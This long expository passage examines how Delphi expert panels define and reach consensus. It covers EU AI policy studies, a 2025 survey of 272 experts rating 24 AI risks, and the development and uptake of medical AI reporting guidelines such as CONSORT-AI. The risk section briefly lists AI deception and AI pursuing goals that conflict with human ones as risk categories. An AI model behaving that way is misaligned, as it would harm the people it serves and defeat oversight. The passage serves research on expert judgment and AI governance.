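Whether the panel agreed about the AI Office depends on the rule. Eighteen people rated how important sufficient resources for it and for national authorities were to keeping EU regulation up to date:

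| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding the shares of the two adjacent ratings chosen most often. A combined share above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. Here 15 of 18 people (83%) chose 4 or 5, so the item reached high consensus.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, has a stricter rule for its five-point ratings. More than 60% of answers must equal the median, and at least 90% must be within one point of it. The item meets the first condition because 12 of 18 people (67%) chose the median, 5. It fails the second because 83% chose 4 or 5, the only ratings within one point of the median. To pass, it would need 17 people at 4 or 5, so two of the three people who gave it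 a 2 or a 3 would have to raise their ratings to at least 4.

Whether the panel's rejection of self-regulation counts as consensus depends even more on the rule used. Exactly 80% disagreed or strongly disagreed, which Ojanen and colleagues counted as high consensus, although their published rule requires more than 80%. The item clearly fails the stricter rule, because only 45% chose the median answer.

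The risk study's consensus rule is not always stricter than the one Ojanen and colleagues use. Suppose 64% of a panel chooses 3, 15% chooses 2 and another 15% chooses 4. The panel has reached consensus under the risk study's rule, because 64% chose the median and 94% chose a score within one point of it. Ojanen and colleagues would call the consensus medium, because no two neighbouring scores together account for more than 79% of the panel.

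Adding neighbouring ratings can also group people who hold an opinion with people who don't. When asked whether governments would soon severely restrict larger AI models, 41% of the European panel answered "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral option. Together, these answers counted as high consensus, though fewer than half the panel had said that restrictions were unlikely.

Organisers who choose a consensus rule after seeing the answers can often choose the result too. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* cites a systematic review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, though most of them still concluded whether it had been reached.

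### Vague principles, narrow panels and questions of value

Critics suspect that broad principles win agreement because they are vague. Almost anyone can support "fairness", but supporters may disagree about which loan applications a bank should refuse. SHERPA's "stakeholder dialogue and scrutiny" was similarly vague, and Santiago and colleagues admitted they could not tell whether respondents all understood it the same way.

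Some evidence supports the other side. When SHERPA's respondents could pick only three measures, testing methods rose from thirteenth place to first, and tools for checking datasets rose from tenth to joint fourth. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes a Delphi study on AI and education in which two items reached consensus only after the organisers added concrete examples. Detail can therefore help a panel agree, at least when the obstacle was unclear wording. Organisers could test for this by following each popular principle with a question about a hard case.

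Another objection is that the panels lean towards Europe and North America. Most of the experts SHERPA invited were European, which probably affected what they noticed. In the first round, nobody mentioned the abuse of people who mine the materials for computers or make the devices. The team added human rights in the supply chain to the second questionnaire, and it ranked fourth from last among the 39 issues.

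Organisers usually reply that a Delphi panel is not meant to be a representative sample. A European panel is appropriate for a study of EU law, such as the policy Delphi. The reply is weaker for SHERPA, whose questions covered human rights in general. Inviting more people would help only if they responded, and fewer than one in five of SHERPA's invitees gave a usable response in any round.

Agreement among experts cannot settle a question of value, even on a perfectly balanced panel. Experts can say what facial recognition does to privacy and how many crimes it helps to solve, but they have no special authority on how much privacy people should give up for safety. Stahl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting as an ethical issue anything that respondents described as one. Their list therefore shows what informed people worry about, without establishing whether those worries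 are justified.

The best argument for expert panels is that most policy disputes are partly about facts. If experts agree that a rule could not be enforced, that matters to people whatever their values. Some organisers have also included people the technology affects. The panel for *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* included patients and caregivers as well as clinicians, educators and ethicists. Patients can describe the harm a mistaken diagnosis does them, which a programmer might underestimate, though a few patients can't speak for all.

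Dissent can also disappear when organisers summarise the answers. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises consensus methods in general for losing the conditions that experts attach to their judgments and for showing too little of how organisers combine the experts' reasoning. For example, a summary can easily list an expert who supports audits "only if the auditor is independent" as simply supporting audits. Drop-out, which has exceeded 90% in some Delphi studies, can also hide dissent. If those who disagree are more likely to leave, the panel will seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind.

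Recruiting replacements between rounds maintains a Delphi panel's size but makes convergence hard to interpret, as changing membership did in Gordon and Helmer's study. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, 23 of 35 invited experts completed the first round, and the organisers recruited four more for the second.

Organisers can at least publish the items that failed to reach consensus. The education study reported that 19 of its 48 items had not reached consensus in the second round. Experts agreed on all seven items about understanding and building knowledge, but on none of the four about emotions, where the middle half of the ratings typically spread over three points. Between the second and third rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same, so most of the disagreement probably did not come from misunderstandings that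 another round would have cleared up.

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a Delphi study about AI that screens children for an eye disease, looked for areas of dissent as well as consensus. It aimed for a panel of 12 to 15 members, small enough for a real conversation. After two surveys, the members met online to review the draft statements, and this final meeting gave dissenters a chance to explain themselves.

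## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The SHERPA study and the policy Delphi on European rules each had fewer than fifty respondents per round. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, ran a much larger Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk. Alexander Saeri and his colleagues asked how much harm 24 kinds of risk could do by 2030, who was most vulnerable and who should address the risks. They published the answers in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri's team, did not influence the data or the analysis.

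The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. The risks in the study range from toxic content to AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Some overlap. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could also cause mass harm by accident or through the AI's misaligned goals. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

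### Recruiting the panel

Saeri's team recruited experts through four channels. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 experts on the panel, the other 109 (40%) came through the self-nomination form or professional networks.

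To qualify, panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most (228) met both criteria. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe and only two were from Africa. Nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, but only the core team of five designed the study and analysed the answers.

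Experts selected the risks they knew about and gave detailed ratings only for those. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### Three rounds, with little record of what changed

The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October and November they saw histograms of the panel's answers, along with anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a far higher retention rate than in the European policy Delphi.

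The paper and its supplement have no table showing how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback mattered. The Delphi study on AI and education did report the share of individual ratings that stayed the same, and other researchers could calculate the equivalent figure here because Saeri's team made their data public. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes only from the third round, while its example for vulnerability covers the second and third. Experts may therefore have had only one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing everyone else's.

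The experts' comments show that some of them changed their minds. One revised their severity scores for competitive dynamics, the pressure to win an AI race, after reading arguments that this pressure could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Another raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, from "minimally" to "highly". Others kept their answers, including one who wrote "I stand by my prior estimates". But Saeri's team picked the published comments partly for clarity and distinctness, so counting them would not show how common each response was.

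The online form also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers in later rounds. This reduced the work, which may be one reason so many stayed to the end. It also made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so if the data turn out to show little movement, that would be weak evidence that the experts had considered the feedback and rejected it.

### The severity scale and the two scenarios

The severity scale has five levels, each with examples for ten areas of harm. Saeri's team adapted it from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and from scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. Three of the ten areas show how it works:

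| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
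| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels. Suppose someone gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. Their estimated chance of catastrophe is 20%, and their mean severity is

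1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.45.

Experts with the same mean severity can give different probabilities of catastrophe. An expert who gives 5 points to minor harm, 45 to substantial and 50 to severe also has a mean severity of 3.45, but gives no points to catastrophic harm. The mean also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so moving ten points from negligible to minor raises it by 0.1, as does moving ten points from severe to catastrophic. Yet the upper limit for financial loss grows a hundredfold with each step from negligible to severe.

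Experts filled in this distribution twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their present practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri's team kept the second description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers with unclear practical meaning.

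This left the experts to imagine the policies themselves, and their assumptions differed widely. One expert, writing about dangerous capabilities, assumed governance of computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. Another, writing about the loss of human autonomy, expected only basic measures such as provenance labels and takedowns. Saeri's team acknowledged that these differences add noise to comparisons between the scenarios.

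### The risks the panel thought most severe

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
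| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order of these five matters little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would change the list. The panel gave AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above its estimate for false information. The intervals reflect only the spread of opinion within the panel, not the chance that the panel as a whole is wrong. Even so, the interval for false information includes values below 10%, so its place among the 18 is uncertain.

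Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts who explained why often pointed to economic structure. One argued that the companies developing AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, which a technical safeguard cannot change.

The largest reductions, of eight to ten percentage points, were for risks that started high. Saeri's team noted that these risks had more room to fall, so a large drop need not mean that experts thought them easier to address. But starting level doesn't fully explain the reductions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics started lower than that from dangerous capabilities, yet it fell by more than half, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by less than half. The experts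 apparently thought that ordinary policy could do a fair amount to address racing between developers.

All 272 experts could also choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. If each expert had picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied with "loss of consensus reality", the erosion of shared facts, at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity. The experts may consider factors that the severity scale doesn't measure, or they may worry more about familiar risks outside their own field.

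### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel rated seven groups from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that provide computing power and data had a median vulnerability rating of 2 for most risks. The panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders had median responsibility ratings of 2 or 3. Among the 14 economic sectors, the panel considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable.

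Saeri's team concluded that those able to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so, because a developer that slows down bears the loss while everyone else shares the benefit. They acknowledged that in aviation and medicine, too, the public is exposed to risks for which engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible. Those industries, however, have compulsory standards and liability rules to close the gap between exposure and responsibility.

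Some of the disagreement about responsibility came from the survey question, which defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but experts gave only one rating. One expert rated governance actors as minimally responsible for AI fraud, because calling them responsible is "like saying that judges are responsible for crimes being committed". Another thought that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, just as people who commit knife crimes bear more than the knife's manufacturer. More evidence about AI would not settle either argument, and Saeri's team described the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative.

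The panel agreed most often on extreme ratings. It reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this contrast may come from the consensus rule, which the paper states in different ways. In the supplement, more than 50% of answers must equal the median. The methods section sets this threshold at 60%, and the chart captions omit the condition. Even the 50% threshold favours extreme ratings. Because 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 means that about half the panel or more answered 5, while a median of 3 can occur with far fewer answers of 3.

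Saeri's team applied none of these rules to severity. They reported averages instead, because they thought standard thresholds did not suit probability distributions. They found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The headline finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe therefore averages divided opinions and does not show a consensus.

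### What counts as a catastrophe

On this scale, "catastrophe" includes $100 billion in losses or a global loss of privacy, as well as the mass death a reader will probably think of. The results don't show which of these an expert had in mind. The scale also treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equivalent, which values one death at $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries usually assume when they assess safety rules. Saeri's team raised a similar problem, suggesting that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

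The financial threshold is the most problematic. It was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the questionnaire by thinking aloud as they answered found this too low, because some risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri's team raised it to $100 billion, which left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

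The scale also doesn't specify whether the losses must come from one event or can add up over five years. Some commenters treated $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) as catastrophic, and commenters on fraud and on cyberattacks said AI-related losses had already passed that level. Anyone who reads the scale this way is predicting that present losses will continue, not that a disaster will happen.

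Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. This is a serious objection to treating the 18 risks as 18 possible disasters. The estimates would be much more informative if the experts had given separate probabilities for a million deaths and for $100 billion in losses.

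Saeri's team replied that they needed one scale to compare very different harms and used the best one they could find. They called 10% a descriptive reference level and warned that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level. Yet they also wrote, citing US guidelines on dam safety, that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. The comparison is convincing for a million deaths but much weaker for a financial loss that a single hurricane can cause.

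Another problem with the claim that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations, is that it includes the welfare of AI systems, although none of the ten areas covers harm to an AI. Some experts said their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri's team left it out of their charts and told readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that it was unimportant, but still counted it among the 24.

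### Averages, specialists and the missing total

The probabilities are means, so a worried minority may have raised them considerably. For example, the mean for dangerous capabilities would be about 21.5% if a fifth of the experts answered 80% and the rest about 7%. The format may also have raised the means, because an expert with no idea what to expect might give each of the five levels 20 points and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. The panel as a whole did not answer this way, since an even split gives a mean severity of 3.00, but unsure experts may still have given the top level more points than they would have if asked for its probability directly.

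Selection probably raised the estimates as well. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and people who specialise in a risk may have chosen it because it worries them. Saeri's team acknowledged both possibilities and cited research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

Saeri's team chose specialists anyway because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. This is a reasonable argument for asking specialists about any one risk, but it works less well for the ranking, because a different group rated each risk. If people who know about weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who know about toxic content, weapons will rank higher even if the dangers are equal. The team could have checked for this by asking every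 expert to rate the same two or three risks.

Saeri's team argued that the estimates were not wildly inflated because they were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since 20% would count as consistent with 2%. The team considered forecasting tournaments hard to compare with the study because the tournaments had given much lower probabilities (0.01–0.35% by 2030) for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

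The study also had no question about the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe. That chance can't be lower than the chance for any single risk, so for someone who held all the panel's average views, it would be at least 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks are not independent, and one AI-assisted cyberattack might count under several of them. The panel's estimates are compatible with almost any figure between 21.5% and 85%, and with some higher ones.

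The estimates are 10% or more for 18 risks and above 5% for the other six, so the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level by September 2030 under business as usual is about two or more. This number is the sum of the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the risks being independent. It is a fairly bold prediction, and people can check it in 2030 if they agree on whether to add losses together and how much of the damage from a scam or a cyberattack to attribute to AI.

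### From the paper to the headlines

The two universities described the overall risk differently. On 3 June 2026, the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* that readers should not combine the separate probabilities into one figure. Two days later, in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, Michael Noetel, one of the core team, summed up the results as a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within five years. That figure is defensible as a lower limit, but many readers will take it for the panel's estimate of the overall risk, which nobody asked the panel to give.

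International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported the results more seriously. Its headline said that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The underlying figure, 21.5%, is the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from such capabilities, not a share of scientists. Coincidentally, 21.6% of the experts picked dangerous capabilities as one of their three main concerns, but in answer to a different question. The article also gave 20% as the chance that AI would do something catastrophic, although the number applied to a single risk.

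Other trade publications were more careful or chose a different emphasis. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the full definition of catastrophe in its first paragraph and reported how widely the top concerns varied. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* opened with heat from data centres, though environmental harm had the fewest raters of the 24 risks.

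Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, was more cautious in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he told Burnham. He wanted business leaders to know which risks experts thought deserved attention now.

The project's website attributes conclusions to the experts that go beyond what they were asked. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, enforced rules and international coordination. But the experts were not asked which measures would work or what they would cost, and the team lists this among the study's limitations.

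### Comparison with 684 US federal documents

The study's first documented use in research came from the same group, with Saeri, Slattery and Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, among the co-authors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) compared the panel's ratings of 14 sectors with the attention each sector received in 684 US federal documents on AI. The documents included both proposed and enacted measures whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify them after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents.

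For each risk, the researchers converted a sector's vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mentioned the sector. For example, the panel considered finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on this risk mentioned finance. With a rating of 5, the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. To get one score for each sector, they squared the gaps for all 24 risks, averaged them and took the square root.

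Finance had the largest gap of any sector. Its median vulnerability was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mentioned it, compared with 392 for public administration. Only 36 of those 93 documents described governance measures for finance in any detail. When the researchers included this level of detail in the score, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

A large gap doesn't show that a sector lacks regulation. The collection generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it, and many such laws already govern banks and hospitals. The omission therefore matters most in the sectors with the largest gaps. Hung and colleagues made this point and presented their scores as a guide to where to look next. They also cautioned that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, so the scores can rank sectors but can't measure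 how much regulation is missing.

The formula has two further weaknesses. Squaring removes the sign, so a sector that gets much more attention than its vulnerability suggests can score as badly as one that gets much less. This probably made little difference here, because most gaps were positive. The formula also counted AI welfare as a gap in every sector because none of the 684 documents mentioned it. Saeri's team had said experts could not interpret the AI welfare question consistently, so Hung and colleagues published a second set of results that excluded it.

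According to MIT Sloan, the MIT group plans to examine public documents from AI developers and other large firms to see whether the firms' responses to the risks are proportionate to the experts' concern.

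## Delphi panels that write reporting rules for medical AI

Medical researchers have used Delphi panels to write reporting guidelines for their own publications. These guidelines are checklists of what a study must disclose so that others can judge it. Suppose a trial finds that doctors who use an AI system detect more bowel polyps than doctors who don't. A hospital thinking of buying the system needs to know which version the doctors used, what happened when an image was blurred, and how the system's output affected their decisions. Trial reports often leave out such details.

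A reporting guideline lists what researchers should report about a study, not how to run it. They can often satisfy an item without having done the work it refers to, for example by saying that they never analysed the system's errors and explaining why. The best-known guideline is CONSORT, for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. It dates from 1996, and the 2010 version has 25 items. Since 2019, several groups have adapted CONSORT and similar guidelines to AI.

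### From literature review to checklist

Most of these groups follow the advice of the EQUATOR Network, an organisation that promotes transparent health research and keeps a catalogue of guidelines. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* divides the work into five stages: literature reviews, a Delphi study, consensus meetings, writing the checklist with an explanation of each item, and publicising it. Other groups also pilot the draft before publication.

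The reviews show what published studies leave out, and the organisers turn these gaps into candidate items. A large Delphi panel then rates the items and suggests more. Finally, a much smaller group meets, considers the panel's ratings as advice, and decides by vote what to include.

### How one item got into CONSORT-AI

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, describe how they extended CONSORT to trials of AI. At the same time, they wrote SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for the protocols that researchers write before a trial begins, and published it separately in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

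In May 2019 Liu's team searched the US trial registry and found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 had finished and seven had published results. The team drew up 29 candidate items from these seven trials, an earlier review of AI for medical imaging, and advice from outside experts. Three items applied only to CONSORT-AI.

One item the team then considered covered poor-quality or missing input data. An AI system that reads heart tracings may fail if the patient moved during the recording. If researchers drop such tracings from a trial without saying so, the system will look more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

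In September 2019 the team invited 169 experts to an online Delphi survey. The first round brought 103 responses and the second 91. Participants rated each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical", and proposed 12 further items.

In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days. For each item, they saw the median and spread of the panel's ratings and any comments, discussed the item openly, then voted anonymously on electronic keypads. The organisers had decided beforehand that an item needed 80% of the votes to pass.

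The item on poor-quality data got 77% of the vote. If all 31 people voted, that was 24 votes, one short of the 25 needed. After a long discussion, the group reworded the item and unanimously supported a second vote, in which it got 97%, or 30 votes out of 31. The final version requires authors to describe how they assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data. SPIRIT-AI has a matching item about the procedure researchers plan to use.

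A strict reading of the threshold would have excluded the item. But six more people voted for it after the wording changed, which suggests that they had objected to the wording rather than the idea, though some may just have wanted to move on after a long discussion. Another 34 people then tried out the draft checklists, and the team made final changes only to the wording. In September 2020 the team published CONSORT-AI with 14 new items and SPIRIT-AI with 15, the additional one covering existing evidence about the AI system.

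The wording that thirty people had agreed on was still difficult to apply. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked published trials against the checklist and disagreed several times about this item. They found it hard to separate from another item, which covers the input data a trial accepts. Some systems for examining the bowel also discard unreadable images automatically, so the item may not apply to them.

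Four years later, a guideline for prediction models included an item very similar to this one. Its organisers had used CONSORT-AI as a source, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the rule is important than if two panels had proposed it independently.

### The later guidelines

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduced DECIDE-AI, which covers the first small-scale use of an AI system in real care, before a large trial. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that use machine learning or older statistical methods to estimate whether a patient has or will develop a condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease.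 The plan for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, combines a modified Delphi process with a pilot.

The broader *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 best practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* distinguishes it from traditional reporting guidelines because it covers how to develop and deploy a trustworthy system rather than what to disclose in a paper.

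Language models needed further rules. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, an audit of radiology research, explains why older checklists fit them badly. A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Developers also train it on so much public data that a researcher may not know whether the test questions were included. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapted TRIPOD to such models. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* introduced CHART, for studies of how well chatbots summarise medical evidence and give health advice.

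The table compares the guidelines by what they cover and who took part.

| Guideline | What it covers | Delphi panel | Consensus meeting | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of randomised trials | 103, then 91 | 31 people | 14 new |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocols for trials | Same panel | Same meeting | 15 new |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use in care | 123, then 138 | 16 people | 17 on AI, 10 general |
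| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Prediction models | 170, then 200 | 28 people | 27 |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Development, testing and use of medical AI | Consortium of 117 | Online meetings | 30 best practices |
| CHART (2025) | Health advice from chatbots | 531 in total | 48 people, three meetings | 12 |

Two of the panels grew between rounds because the organisers admitted new members. For DECIDE-AI, 110 people completed both rounds and 28 joined in the second. These changes matter less than they would in a forecasting study, because the organisers wanted a usable checklist rather than a measure of convergence.

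The Delphi rounds rejected few items. Of the 54 items in the first DECIDE-AI survey, 52 had a median rating of at least 7 out of 9. In the second TRIPOD+AI round, 58 of the 59 items reached the 70% threshold. Panellists can call an item important without taking on the work of reporting it. SHERPA's panel on AI ethics had been more selective when its members could pick only three of 15 measures. A similar limit might lead a reporting panel to produce a shorter checklist, and several DECIDE-AI experts worried that their checklist covered too much for a single paper.

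The two DECIDE-AI items with lower ratings were both about health economics. Their median rating was 6, but the middle half of the ratings ran from 2 to 9, so the panel was sharply divided. Many commenters thought costs belonged in a separate evaluation, and Vasey's team dropped both items. The team learned more from the written answers, which ran to almost 44,000 words in the first round and included 64 proposals for new items. It added nine items for the second round.

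### Agreement as part of the aim

The Delphi method suits writing reporting guidelines better than it suits forecasting. A reporting guideline is a norm that works only if authors, reviewers and editors accept it, so agreement among them is part of the organisers' goal as well as a sign that the rules are sensible. In forecasting, a panel's agreement that AGI will arrive in 2040 does not make the date correct.

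This also explains whom the panels invite. Vasey's team recruited from 20 groups, including journal editors, regulators, hospital managers, engineers and patients. Editors at the CONSORT-AI meeting reported that submitted papers often left out details of the AI system. Their evidence supported the new items, which they could also help enforce.

In the DECIDE-AI guideline, Vasey and colleagues acknowledged that consensus guidelines have a "tendency [...] towards conservatism". The group left out two much-discussed topics, explainability (whether users can understand why a system gives an answer) and how far users trust the system, because researchers have no accepted way to measure either. The FUTURE-AI consortium included explainability, which was easier because a broad principle doesn't need an agreed measure. Leaving it out of DECIDE-AI was reasonable for a checklist, but doesn't mean the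 topic is unimportant.

Small meetings make the process more cautious. DECIDE-AI used the same 80% threshold as CONSORT-AI, so if all 16 members of the meeting voted, four could block an item that most of the 138 Delphi participants wanted. The smaller group can consider an argument properly, but it also has a lot of power over rules that thousands of researchers may have to follow.

### Journals and the audits

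Journals' uptake of CONSORT-AI has been disappointing, if acceptance is part of the aim. Liu's group wrote to the editors of more than 110 medical journals about it. Martindale and colleagues found 65 trials of AI in 52 journals, and in May 2023 they checked each journal's instructions to authors. Two journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, whereas 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. The two that required CONSORT-AI were The Lancet Digital Health and The Lancet Gastroenterology, and the group that developed it included a member from their publisher. This fits the idea that people enforce rules they helped to write, but two journals are very little evidence.

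The trials themselves did better. Martindale's team included only trials whose authors had submitted them after CONSORT-AI came out, and searched up to September 2022. The median trial met 90% of all 51 items and subitems, old and new, and 86% of the 14 on AI. The average hides large differences between the AI items:

| What authors should report | Trials that met the item |
|---|---|
| The system's output | 100% |
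| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% |
| Analysis of the system's errors, or why there was none | 77% |
| Handling of poor-quality or unavailable data | 63% |
| Whether others can access the system or its code | 42% |
| Which version of the algorithm the trial used | 20% |

The items with perfect scores are difficult to leave out, because it is hard to describe a trial of a diagnostic system without mentioning what the system produces. The trials did worst on details that authors tend to forget or would prefer not to disclose, which are the ones a checklist is most useful for. Martindale's team also counted an item as met if it did not apply to a trial, so the true reporting rates among trials where it did apply may be lower.

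It is hard to say how much of the 90% is due to CONSORT-AI. Only ten of the 65 papers mentioned using it, and their median was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline. Authors who use a checklist may be more careful in general, so the 12-point gap could overstate the checklist's effect. The audit had no comparison group of trials from before 2020, and later trials in the sample did not score better than earlier ones. Liu and several other developers of CONSORT-AI were among the auditors. They saw this as an advantage because they knew what each item meant, and they did report results that reflected badly on their own checklist.

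Studies of language models have larger reporting gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies of chatbots. None published its full prompts (the instructions given to the model), and three disclosed nothing about them. One cited TRIPOD-LLM, and the other seven cited no guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applies TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and finds similar omissions in data, prompts and code. Studies written before a guideline came out could not have followed it, so these results are stronger evidence of a need for the rules than of noncompliance.

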